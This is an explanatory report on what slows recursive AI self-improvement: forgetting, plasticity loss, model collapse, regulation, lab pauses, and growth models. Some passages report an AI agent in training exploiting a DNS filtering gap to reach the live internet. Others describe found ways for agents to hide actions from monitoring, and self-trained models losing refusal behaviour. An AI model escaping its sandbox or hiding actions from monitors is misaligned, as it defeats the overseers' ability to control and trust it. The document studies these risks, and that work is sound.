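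An example with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how training a model on a new task can make it worse at an old one. Suppose the model's answer to the old task is *a* + *b*, which should equal 10, and its answer to the new task is *a* + 2*b*, which should equal 20. Both weights start at 5, so the old answer is right and the new one is 15. Training on the new task alone raises *a* to 6 and *b* to 7, because *b* has twice as much effect as *a* on the new answer. The new answer is now 20, but the old one has risen to 13. One pair of values gives the right answer to both tasks (*a* = 0 and *b* = 10), and training on both together would reach it.

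This resembles a cascade in a firm where almost every unit constrains every other, except that training adjusts all the weights together, while a firm repairs its units one after another. If the training examples cover both the old task and the new one, the repair happens at the same time as the change, so tight links don't cause the long delays they cause in a firm.

Damage from changing a model's weights is easy to miss. When the finance office in a firm changes its rules, the sales department soon learns that its invoices are wrong. But training corrects only errors on the examples it includes, so a developer has to think to test for a lost skill, and a large model has far more skills than anyone has tests for. Developers can restore the old weights, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

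### A model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, explain how SEAL, the system in which a model writes its own material for fine-tuning, learns facts:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. The system fine-tunes the model on that list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
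4. The system finds the lists that led to the best answers and trains the model to write more like them.

The fourth step brings SEAL close to recursive self-improvement because it improves the model's ability to write its own training material. The table shows how many questions a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly.

| Training material | After one passage | After 200 passages together |
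|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own lists, without step 4 | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own lists, after step 4 | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Two rounds of step 4 were enough to overtake GPT-4.1's lists, and each further round added less. In another test, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. But the test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them with the right training settings. Settings designed by people reached 100%.

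The edits also interfered with one another. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages and made a new edit for each, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it never collapsed completely. SEAL had no safeguard against this. *STABLE* (2025) adds one by testing each edit for forgetting before accepting it.

SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to test one edit because it has to fine-tune and evaluate a whole model. If the tests run one at a time, a round with 50 passages and five possible edits for each takes two to three hours, not counting any checks on the model's older skills.

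### Forgetting earlier skills

Neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones. Researchers have known about this since the 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it with a tiny model that learned to add numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, and finally do a different kind of addition. Learning each new task wiped out the earlier skills.

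One remedy for forgetting was to have the model generate examples of its old tasks before it learned the next one, then train on those examples too. This eliminated the forgetting. A similar method worked almost as well when a model with a billion weights learned a language for designing computer chips. A self-editing model could therefore protect its skills without its original training data, although it would also preserve its old mistakes.

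This works only if the model has room for more. In the two-weight example, suppose a third task requires 2*a* + *b* to equal 12. No values of *a* and *b* suit all three tasks, so the model has to get at least one wrong. Marek and colleagues found the same conflict in models with 6 million weights. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing any English. Another, trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, was nearly full, and its English got worse as its Spanish improved. Developers often train small models for a very long time so that they perform well but need little computing power to run, and those models may be the hardest to keep improving.

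Forgetting also depends on how a model learns. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on a new task. The tests covered mathematics, science questions, tool use and a simulated robot.

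Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour less than supervised training does. In one experiment, a small network had to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for any other even digit. Supervised training, which supplies the answers, could force the network to switch from one correct answer to another, whereas reinforcement learning let it keep the one it was already most likely to give. When the researchers supplied answers that required as little change as possible, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

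Results since then are mixed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when large robot models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning left more of a model's internal circuits intact, but the model learned the new task more slowly. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that earlier tests often used tasks that were too similar, or old enough for the model to have seen them already. When they used five recent and varied tasks, from medical textbooks to financial charts, reinforcement learning still caused substantial forgetting. Small changes on a new task protect old skills only if the tasks are similar enough, and a model that keeps improving will sometimes have to learn things unlike anything it knows.

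### Losing the ability to learn

Forgetting destroys past gains, but a model can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Losing plasticity threatens recursive self-improvement more directly because it makes the next gain harder.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, then another two, through thousands of pairs. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a very simple model, and sometimes worse, although the tasks had not become harder. Resetting a tiny share of the least-used parts of the network at each step prevented the decline.

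The same decline occurs in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Practice with other languages helped most of the models at first, but eventually every model got worse at learning Vietnamese. They estimated when the decline begins:

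blocks of training before the decline = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of weights)^0.8269

Each block is 5 billion tokens. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the number of tokens before the decline by about 1.8, so making a model larger postpones the decline but doesn't prevent it. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

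These effects are small. The largest model's score for learning Vietnamese improved by only slightly more than 1.5% before it began to worsen. For a model with a trillion weights, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, though such a model would be 3,000 times larger than any in the study. This is weak evidence that a large model would stall soon, but better evidence against unlimited self-editing with standard training methods, since nobody yet knows what causes the decline in language models or whether resets would prevent it.

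### Learning from its own output

Successive models could also run short of human text and train on text that earlier models wrote. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degrade if each generation trains indiscriminately on such output, an effect they called model collapse. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to photocopying a photocopy until fine detail turns into a grey smudge.

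When a model trains on its predecessor's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a model has learned to use an unusual phrase in one of every thousand documents, and it writes a thousand documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, the successor can't learn it, and neither can any later model that trains only on its predecessor's output.

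Keeping the human data prevents that permanent loss. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors level off when developers add each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data. In the example, the phrase would still be in the human documents, so every generation would have another chance to learn it.

Dohmatob and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that even a tiny share of generated data can trigger collapse, as cited in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). But collapse here means that adding more data stops improving the model, which can happen without each generation being worse than the last. Both findings can therefore be right, because human data may keep successive models from degrading while generated data still doesn't improve them.

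A model can keep improving by training on data it generates only if that data is better than what it would normally write. Genewein and colleagues suggest using extra computing power to improve the model's answers before training on them, or keeping only the good ones. This is easiest for programs and proofs, since software can check many of them, and harder for essays or research plans. If it works for enough kinds of tasks, a shortage of human data might slow progress without stopping it.

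### Losing safety behaviour

A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also depends on its weights, and training for something else can weaken it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call self-improvement with unintended harmful results "misevolution". They tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself coding tasks and learns by solving them, and found that every model became less safe. This can happen even when the self-generated training data contains nothing explicitly harmful.

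Safety declined gradually when the training was repeated with a safety test every ten steps. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

Fixed weights don't guarantee safe behaviour either. Shao and colleagues also tested an agent based on a model with 480 billion weights, which at first refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then did three rounds of ordinary programming work and saved lessons from them in its memory. With those lessons, it refused only 54.4%, though its weights had not changed. Telling it to treat the lessons as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. But an operator can remove a bad memory more easily than a bad lesson in the weights, which is spread among everything else the model has learned.

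*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes experiments in which models were repeatedly trained on their own answers, with harmless feedback. The answers were all safe at the start, but one model went from complying with 31% of 440 unsafe test requests to complying with 97%. Performance on mathematics and on following instructions held up, so a developer who tested only those skills would have missed the change. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 32 billion weights.

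Abdel Sadek and colleagues report results from roughly the point in training where the damage was greatest, and training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the damage. Ordinary self-training may therefore be much less risky. The researchers suspect that each round slightly changes how the model begins its answers, and that later rounds amplify the change.

Agents that improve themselves in other ways show smaller but similar losses. In *SEABench* (2026), self-improved agents completed more tasks in nearly every setting, but 32% of their attempts had safety failures, compared with 24% for unchanged agents. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), agents that improved by saving reusable skills became more useful in 15 of 21 settings and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17.

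Safety doesn't have to decline, however, because the result depends on what the process rewards. *SafeEvolve* (2026) made safety one of the aims of self-improvement, and its agents became harder to attack and less likely to help with harmful requests, without a broad loss of usefulness.

### Replacing the old model

Developers can avoid much of this damage by discarding the old network and training a new one from scratch on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to add a large amount of new data.

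One of their experiments shows why this can be worthwhile. A network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, five at a time, while continuing to train on the earlier ones. At first its earlier training helped, and it did better than a new network trained on the same objects. After 40 kinds its ability to learn began to decline, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

Training a new model from scratch resembles the way an industry renews itself when new firms replace old ones. The new firm has no entrenched routines, and the new model has none of the damage that built up in its predecessor's weights. But the new model can inherit much more than the new firm can. Someone who leaves a firm to start another can take their experience but must leave most of the firm's records, equipment and customers behind. An AI developer can keep the data, code, designs and training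 methods used to make the old model, along with any software, proofs or research the old model has produced.

The successor can therefore relearn most of what its predecessor knew. It may lose what the predecessor learned later, unless the developer has a record of it. SEAL's lists would be easy to pass on because they are text. A skill learned through trial and error is harder to transfer, though the old model can produce examples of the skill for the new one to learn from, a method called distillation.

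Distillation can also pass on unwanted traits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe earlier research in which one model passed a preference for owls to another through seemingly unrelated data, such as number sequences. A successor that learns from its predecessor's output therefore doesn't start completely fresh.

A developer can also keep selling its old model until the new one is ready, whereas an established company may fail when a start-up overtakes it.

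The main drawback of retraining is its cost. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that retraining a large language model could cost millions of dollars. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Each year, investment has grown about 2.5 times, and a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. Better algorithms have also cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance each year, to about a third of what it was the year before.

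Suppose the best model today costs $100 million to train. If these trends continue, matching it in two years will cost about $5 million, but training the best model of that time will cost about $625 million. The cost of improving on the best model therefore rises even as the cost of replacing a model with an equally good one falls.

Developers often save money by starting from an existing model. They can also go back to a version saved after the first stage of training and repeat only the later stages, which removes the damage from later edits. This saves less than it once did, because the later stages now sometimes use more computing power than the first.

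Replacing a model also takes time. If a training run lasts three months, a developer can complete at most four generations a year, however many researchers or AI agents it has. A system like SEAL can try an edit in under a minute, but the damage from its edits accumulates. A line of models might therefore make small changes quickly and wait for a new training run to make large ones. That would also let people keep some control over the pace, because a model can't train a much larger successor without access to a laboratory's computers.

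## Do outside demands for reliability slow changes to AI systems?

In inertia theory, firms become hard to change partly because customers, investors and courts reward predictable conduct. AI developers also have customers, investors and regulators who affect how fast they change their models. But a developer can keep selling an old model alongside a new one, and can use a new model privately for months before outsiders have a chance to object.

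### Users who wanted the old model back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu in ChatGPT. Many people had used GPT-4o daily for over a year, and users protested. Some had built their working habits around it, and others were fond of its warm manner and wrote about losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying users, and it returned within a week. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any later withdrawal.

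This is the kind of pressure that Hannan and Freeman described, and OpenAI quickly gave in to it by running both models. But it kept GPT-5 and went on developing its successors. Unlike a firm with a single sales force, OpenAI needed only enough computers to keep the old version running. Businesses that build software on OpenAI's models could already request a dated version, which stays the same until OpenAI retires it.

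GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove the model on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protests delayed the withdrawal of an old model, but there is no sign that they delayed the release of a new one.

A familiar model isn't necessarily a reliable one, and users who are attached to a model may want to keep its faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

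### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Regulators can delay a change more than customers can. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, including software that reads scans. A significant change to such a device normally needs another review. The FDA's target for the most common kind of review is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. If a company wanted to retrain its software four times a year, with each version building on the last, the reviews could take nearly the whole year.

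The FDA can approve some changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another application. In February 2020, the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with an early plan of this kind. Congress wrote the arrangement into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

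These plans remove much of the delay from routine improvement, but they don't suit recursive self-improvement. A plan fixes in advance both the kinds of change and the method of making them, so it allows repeated improvement only by the same method. If the software found a better way to retrain itself, using it would probably require a new review, as would a valuable change that nobody had foreseen.

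### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois, the three American states with the most relevant laws, do not require a comparable review of general-purpose models. All three require large developers to have frameworks for managing serious risks, CPO Magazine reports. The table adds dates and reporting limits from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

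| Law | Takes effect | Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | From 2028 |

California also requires a large developer to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it releases the model. These duties take staff time, but none makes a developer wait for official approval of a change. They could still slow a developer indirectly, because a company that must publish its safety rules and disclose its failures has more to lose by rushing.

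### OpenAI's checks on itself

The longest delays so far have come from a developer's own decisions, made under outside pressure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

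In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument for safety based on evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as a goal it has not yet reached.

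An incident that same month showed how a safety case can fail. On September 20, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which matches internet names to network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

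Only the second assumption held. Monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But stopping the run took about two and a half hours, as 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI has since described a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though somebody must still decide to give that order.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It says the pause ran from September 20 to October 1, or eleven days. Some projects probably lost less time, because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided to pause the other work later. The affected run lost more, because OpenAI won't restart it, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

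The pause was OpenAI's second in three months. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the earlier one, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI expects to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

### Eleven days out of how many?

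OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra about thirteen months later, in early September 2026. Eleven days is about 3% of that interval. But smaller releases come much more often. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, a little over two months later, and eleven days is about a sixth of that interval.

Neither percentage measures how much later a model arrived. A release may slip by less than eleven days, because researchers can write code, study old results and plan experiments during a pause. It may slip by more if teams have to move their work to new systems before they can resume. In August, many of OpenAI's projects were still waiting to be moved after the two-week pause had ended.

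Routine monitoring could delay work more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it covers. If all of a laboratory's work were monitored model activity and it could get no more computers, a ten-week project would take twelve weeks. The delay should be smaller in practice, because some computing power goes into other work, such as updating weights, and laboratories keep buying more. If computing power grew fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for the largest training runs, it would rise by 20% in about seven weeks.

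### Release rules and internal work

A model can start helping to build its successor as soon as staff can use it, even without a public release. The important interval for recursive self-improvement is therefore the generation time, the time between a gain in capability and its use in producing the next gain.

How much a review before release slows AI development depends on whether the laboratory can use the model while it waits. For example, a laboratory might need four months to produce each model with the help of the last one, and a regulator might take two months to review each model before release. If staff can use the model during the review, the public gets it two months late, but the laboratory can still produce three models a year. If staff also have to wait, each generation takes six months instead of four, and the laboratory produces only two a year.

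A release rule can still slow the laboratory, because sales of the new model may pay for the next training run and customers find faults that staff miss. A laboratory with plenty of money and good internal tests would be slowed much less. Keeping models private for longer could also widen the gap between what a laboratory can do and what outsiders know it can do.

The September pause did the opposite of a release rule. It stopped internal research while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, as 北京商报 notes. Customers who only wanted a dependable product had little reason to notice the pause.

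Several other measures also reach internal work:

- **Capability thresholds.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the company named Astra as its first Critical model because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.
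- **Limits on staff use.** OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).
- **Outside assessors.** OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme, announced in November 2026, that brings four organizations into the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring.
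- **Reports on internal use.** California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

The last two give outsiders information but not the power to stop a training run. The first two can stop work, but OpenAI applies them to itself. Under the framework, an internal group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders may reject its advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the European Union's AI Act, covers models released to the public and only some risks from internal use.

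A developer can choose to slow down, but outsiders have few ways to make it slow its internal work. In Hannan and Freeman's account, customers could leave a firm that became erratic, but outsiders have no such option with a research model that isn't for sale.

### A request for shared tools

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Clark prints the statement in full in *Import AI 467* and lists among its signatories the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence,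 and chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories want the option of slowing down later but don't call for a stop or a pause. Their reason is competition, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Every laboratory might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others choose. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also sees pacing as a collective action problem.

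Governments may be too slow to control the pace of AI development. A September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged laboratories to agree on a pace among themselves, with independent verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. This slowness is structural inertia in the regulator, and it could be a bigger obstacle to pacing than inertia in the firms.

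OpenAI went further on November 30, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a lab would need to pass it.

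### Is the delay worth its cost?

The flaws found during checks are the best evidence for delay. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found several unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and the exercise also revealed a weakness in Brotli, a compression tool that many other programs use. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes an earlier review in which two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several problems, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified the fixes.

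Delay without testing would not have revealed these flaws. A laboratory that makes half as many changes a year, each as dangerous as before, roughly halves its yearly risk but faces the same total risk for the same progress. If it uses the extra time to catch nine in ten dangerous changes, it cuts the risk of each change by 90%. An eleven-day pause with intensive testing may therefore protect people better than a much longer pause without it.

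Demands for reliability also have drawbacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that a 20% computing overhead will reduce profits and make it harder for new companies to build leading models, and that keeping advanced training paused will delay new AI agents. Slow approval also delays repairs. A hospital with a faulty scan reader needs the corrected version as soon as possible, but a review that prevents bad updates can also keep the faulty version in use longer.

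Another objection is that a careful laboratory may lose its lead to a careless one. President Donald Trump made this argument about countries in September 2026, saying that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. If rivals do not slow down, a pause by one laboratory may only change who builds the most capable system. This is a stronger argument against one laboratory pausing alone than against the shared tools that the signatories requested.

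Shared rules would also need a clear standard for resuming work. In September OpenAI said it would restart training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left that judgment to the company. Without an agreed test, competition may push a laboratory to resume too soon, and a regulator that takes the blame for accidents may wait too long to allow it.

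## Do these frictions stop compounding or only slow it?

Pauses, failed tests and misunderstood instructions all slow a laboratory down. Whether they could stop its improvements from compounding depends on how much the delay from each grows as the laboratory's AI gets better. Similarly, an investor who loses half of every year's returns to fees still gets rich, but it takes longer. If the fees rise steeply as the fortune grows, the investor may never get far ahead of anyone else.

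### Constant and growing frictions

Let *A* be an AI system's ability to do AI research, and suppose it grows like this:

growth in *A* per month = *k* × *A*ᵖ

The number *k* sets the speed, and the exponent *p* determines how much present ability adds to further growth. If *p* is 1, *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every month. If *p* is below 1, the percentage shrinks as *A* rises. If *p* is above 1, the percentage grows, and *A* reaches infinity by a definite date. No real system is likely to do that, so something missing from the equation would have to slow growth before then.

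Suppose *A* starts at 1, *k* is 0.1 and *p* is 1.2. Then *A* becomes infinite at month 50. A friction that always halves *k* moves the date to month 100 and changes nothing else. A friction that instead divides growth by *A*^0.3 has no effect at first but halves growth by the time *A* is 10. It lowers *p* to 0.9, so *A* keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

| Month | *A* with no friction | *A* with *k* halved | *A* with a friction that grows as *A*^0.3 |
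|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 3,125 | 13 | 29 |
| 50 | infinite | 32 | 58 |
| 75 | – | 1,024 | 269 |
| 90 | – | 100,000 | 613 |
| 100 | – | infinite | 1,024 |

For the first five years, the system with *k* halved is the less capable of the two slowed systems. Anyone who judged the frictions by their effects during that period would be wrong about which is more serious.

The growing friction prevents runaway growth but doesn't stop compounding. With *p* at 0.9, each gain still helps produce the next, and *A* rises about a thousandfold in 100 months. Gains stop contributing to later gains only if *p* falls to zero.

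### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for the growth of ideas that researchers have since adapted to AI. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains the adaptation. Here *A* is efficiency, meaning how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and *L* is the total amount of research labour:

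growth in *A* = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If it is lower, they partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research labour. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and if the number of computers stays fixed:

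*p* = 1 + λ − β

Growth runs away if λ is larger than β, that is, if the labour added by each gain outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next one.

This also explains why evidence about research in firms can't settle the question for AI. Falling research productivity suggests that β is above zero there. But an AI laboratory's product can do research itself, whereas a firm that makes widgets has to pay for more researchers out of its sales.

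Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) approaches the same condition by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows. The ratio of the two, often written *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In Jones's equation it equals λ/β. If AI labour is the only growing input and λ is 1, then:

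*p* = 2 − 1/*r*

An *r* of 1.25 gives the *p* of 1.2 in the opening example, and an *r* of 1 gives exponential growth.

For language models, Forethought cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running an equally good model halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The study uses a halving time of six months for both and concludes that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which means *r* is probably above 1.

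That conclusion is sensitive to small errors. If efficiency doubles every six months and research effort every seven and a half, *r* is 1.25. If effort instead doubles every five months, *r* is 0.83 and *p* is 0.8. The uncertainty range for the training figure alone was five to fourteen months. Rates of improvement also differ widely between fields. Efficiency in image recognition took about fifteen months to double, and nearly half of the algorithm types in a broader survey barely improved for decades.

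The model also covers only gains in efficiency. Ord points out that a laboratory could make its AI more intelligent too, so real progress might be faster than the model predicts.

### Which frictions grow with capability?

The monitoring that adds 20% to OpenAI's computing costs is a constant friction as long as the percentage stays the same. It reduces *k* by about a sixth and doesn't change *p*.

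Review by people is different because the number of reviewers doesn't rise with the AI's output. Suppose a laboratory's staff can check a hundred proposed changes a month, and each sound change adds the same amount to *A*. While the AI proposes fifty a month, the limit has no effect. Once it proposes a thousand, the laboratory still adopts at most a hundred, so *A* grows linearly and *p* is zero. A fixed number of reviewers can therefore stop compounding completely. The laboratory could avoid this limit by having AI check the changes, but the checker might share the flaws of the work it checks.

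Coordination costs reduce λ. If doubling the number of agents increases their research output by only 60%, λ is about 0.68. With β at 0.8, *p* falls from 1.2 to 0.88. So coordination problems no worse than those of many firms could prevent the runaway, provided the efficiency gains go into running more agents. If they go into making each agent faster or more capable, the group doesn't have to grow and this loss mostly disappears.

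The risk of a disastrous change can also be a growing friction, because an operator that releases changes more often must test each one more thoroughly to keep its monthly risk steady. Whether testing then takes up a growing share of the work depends on how much the tests improve.

Control loss enters these equations mostly through the checks that developers add in response.

### The time each round takes

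In the opening example, every gain speeds up growth immediately. In practice, gains are delayed because a laboratory must train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord therefore divides growth into steps that each last one generation time.

Suppose a generation takes five months and the growth during it depends on the value of *A* at its start. With *k* at 0.1 and *p* at 1.2, *A* is about 370 at month 50, when the original equation reached infinity. Growth is still speeding up, since the first generation multiplies *A* by 1.5 and the tenth by 2.4. But *A* is finite at month 50 for any value of *p*, because ten finite gains add up to a finite total.

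A self-improving system could become infinitely capable in a finite time only if it went through infinitely many generations in that time. This would be possible if the generations took 24 months, then 12, then 6 and so on, because they would add up to 48 months. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and so halve the time to the next doubling. Generations of 24, 12, 8 and 6 months, where the *n*th takes 24/*n*, would not shrink fast enough. Their total length grows without limit, so there is no date by which the system would have completed infinitely many of them.

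Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but the gains from doing so soon run out if nothing else changes. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and new ways of making chips can take decades.

Ord finds it quite plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over research and shortens each generation. It would then settle into exponential growth, much faster than before, once generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off as capability nears some limit. Genewein and colleagues also expect friction to bend accelerating growth into an S-shape well before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI research.

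A fixed delay, such as a three-month training run or a two-month review, therefore rules out a true runaway but doesn't stop compounding. It may not keep progress at a manageable pace either. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, a laboratory would make a decade of ordinary progress every year.

### Gain, hardness and delay

A model published in September 2026 gives organizational frictions a more direct role. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number *R* that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

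*R* = gain × share that gets through / hardness

The gain is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity without frictions. Only part of this effect gets through testing, integration and training to reach the next model. Hardness is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. A small improvement leads to a bigger one in the next cycle if *R* is above 1, but its effects fade from cycle to cycle if *R* is below 1.

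If the gain is 0.6 and the hardness is 0.4, *R* is 1.5 when the whole effect gets through and 0.75 when half does. If we ignore the delay and hold these values constant, *p* is 1.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, the same exponents as in the opening example.

Losing half of something can stop runaway improvement, depending on what the laboratory loses. A laboratory that wastes half its total output always runs at half its potential speed. But if it passes on only half of each improvement's potential effect on research, it falls further behind its potential with every round. Failed evaluations, slow human review and a lack of secure places to run experiments can all cause this second loss. A laboratory can reduce it without removing people from the loop. Burtsev notes that a laboratory with many human researchers can pass on most of the gain if they assess and use the AI's work efficiently,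 while a highly autonomous one may pass on little if its results keep failing their tests.

In the basic version of this model, hiring more people or buying more computers doesn't change *R*. Both speed up progress but also use up the easier ideas sooner. A laboratory's progress can therefore be very fast without compounding, or start compounding before anyone notices.

The delay limits how fast capability can compound. However much research a laboratory does, the extra capability from one improvement can grow by a factor of at most *R* per development cycle. With an *R* of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 per year. A three-month cycle raises that limit to about 5.

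Hardness also rises as a method approaches its limits, which eventually pushes *R* below 1 again. A new architecture or training method could start another burst. Burtsev gives an example with two thresholds, one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and one for superintelligence. Without help from AI, it takes 24 years to reach AGI and another 72 to reach superintelligence. Weak feedback, with *R* always below 1, cuts the 72 years to 53, while strong feedback cuts them to less than six months.

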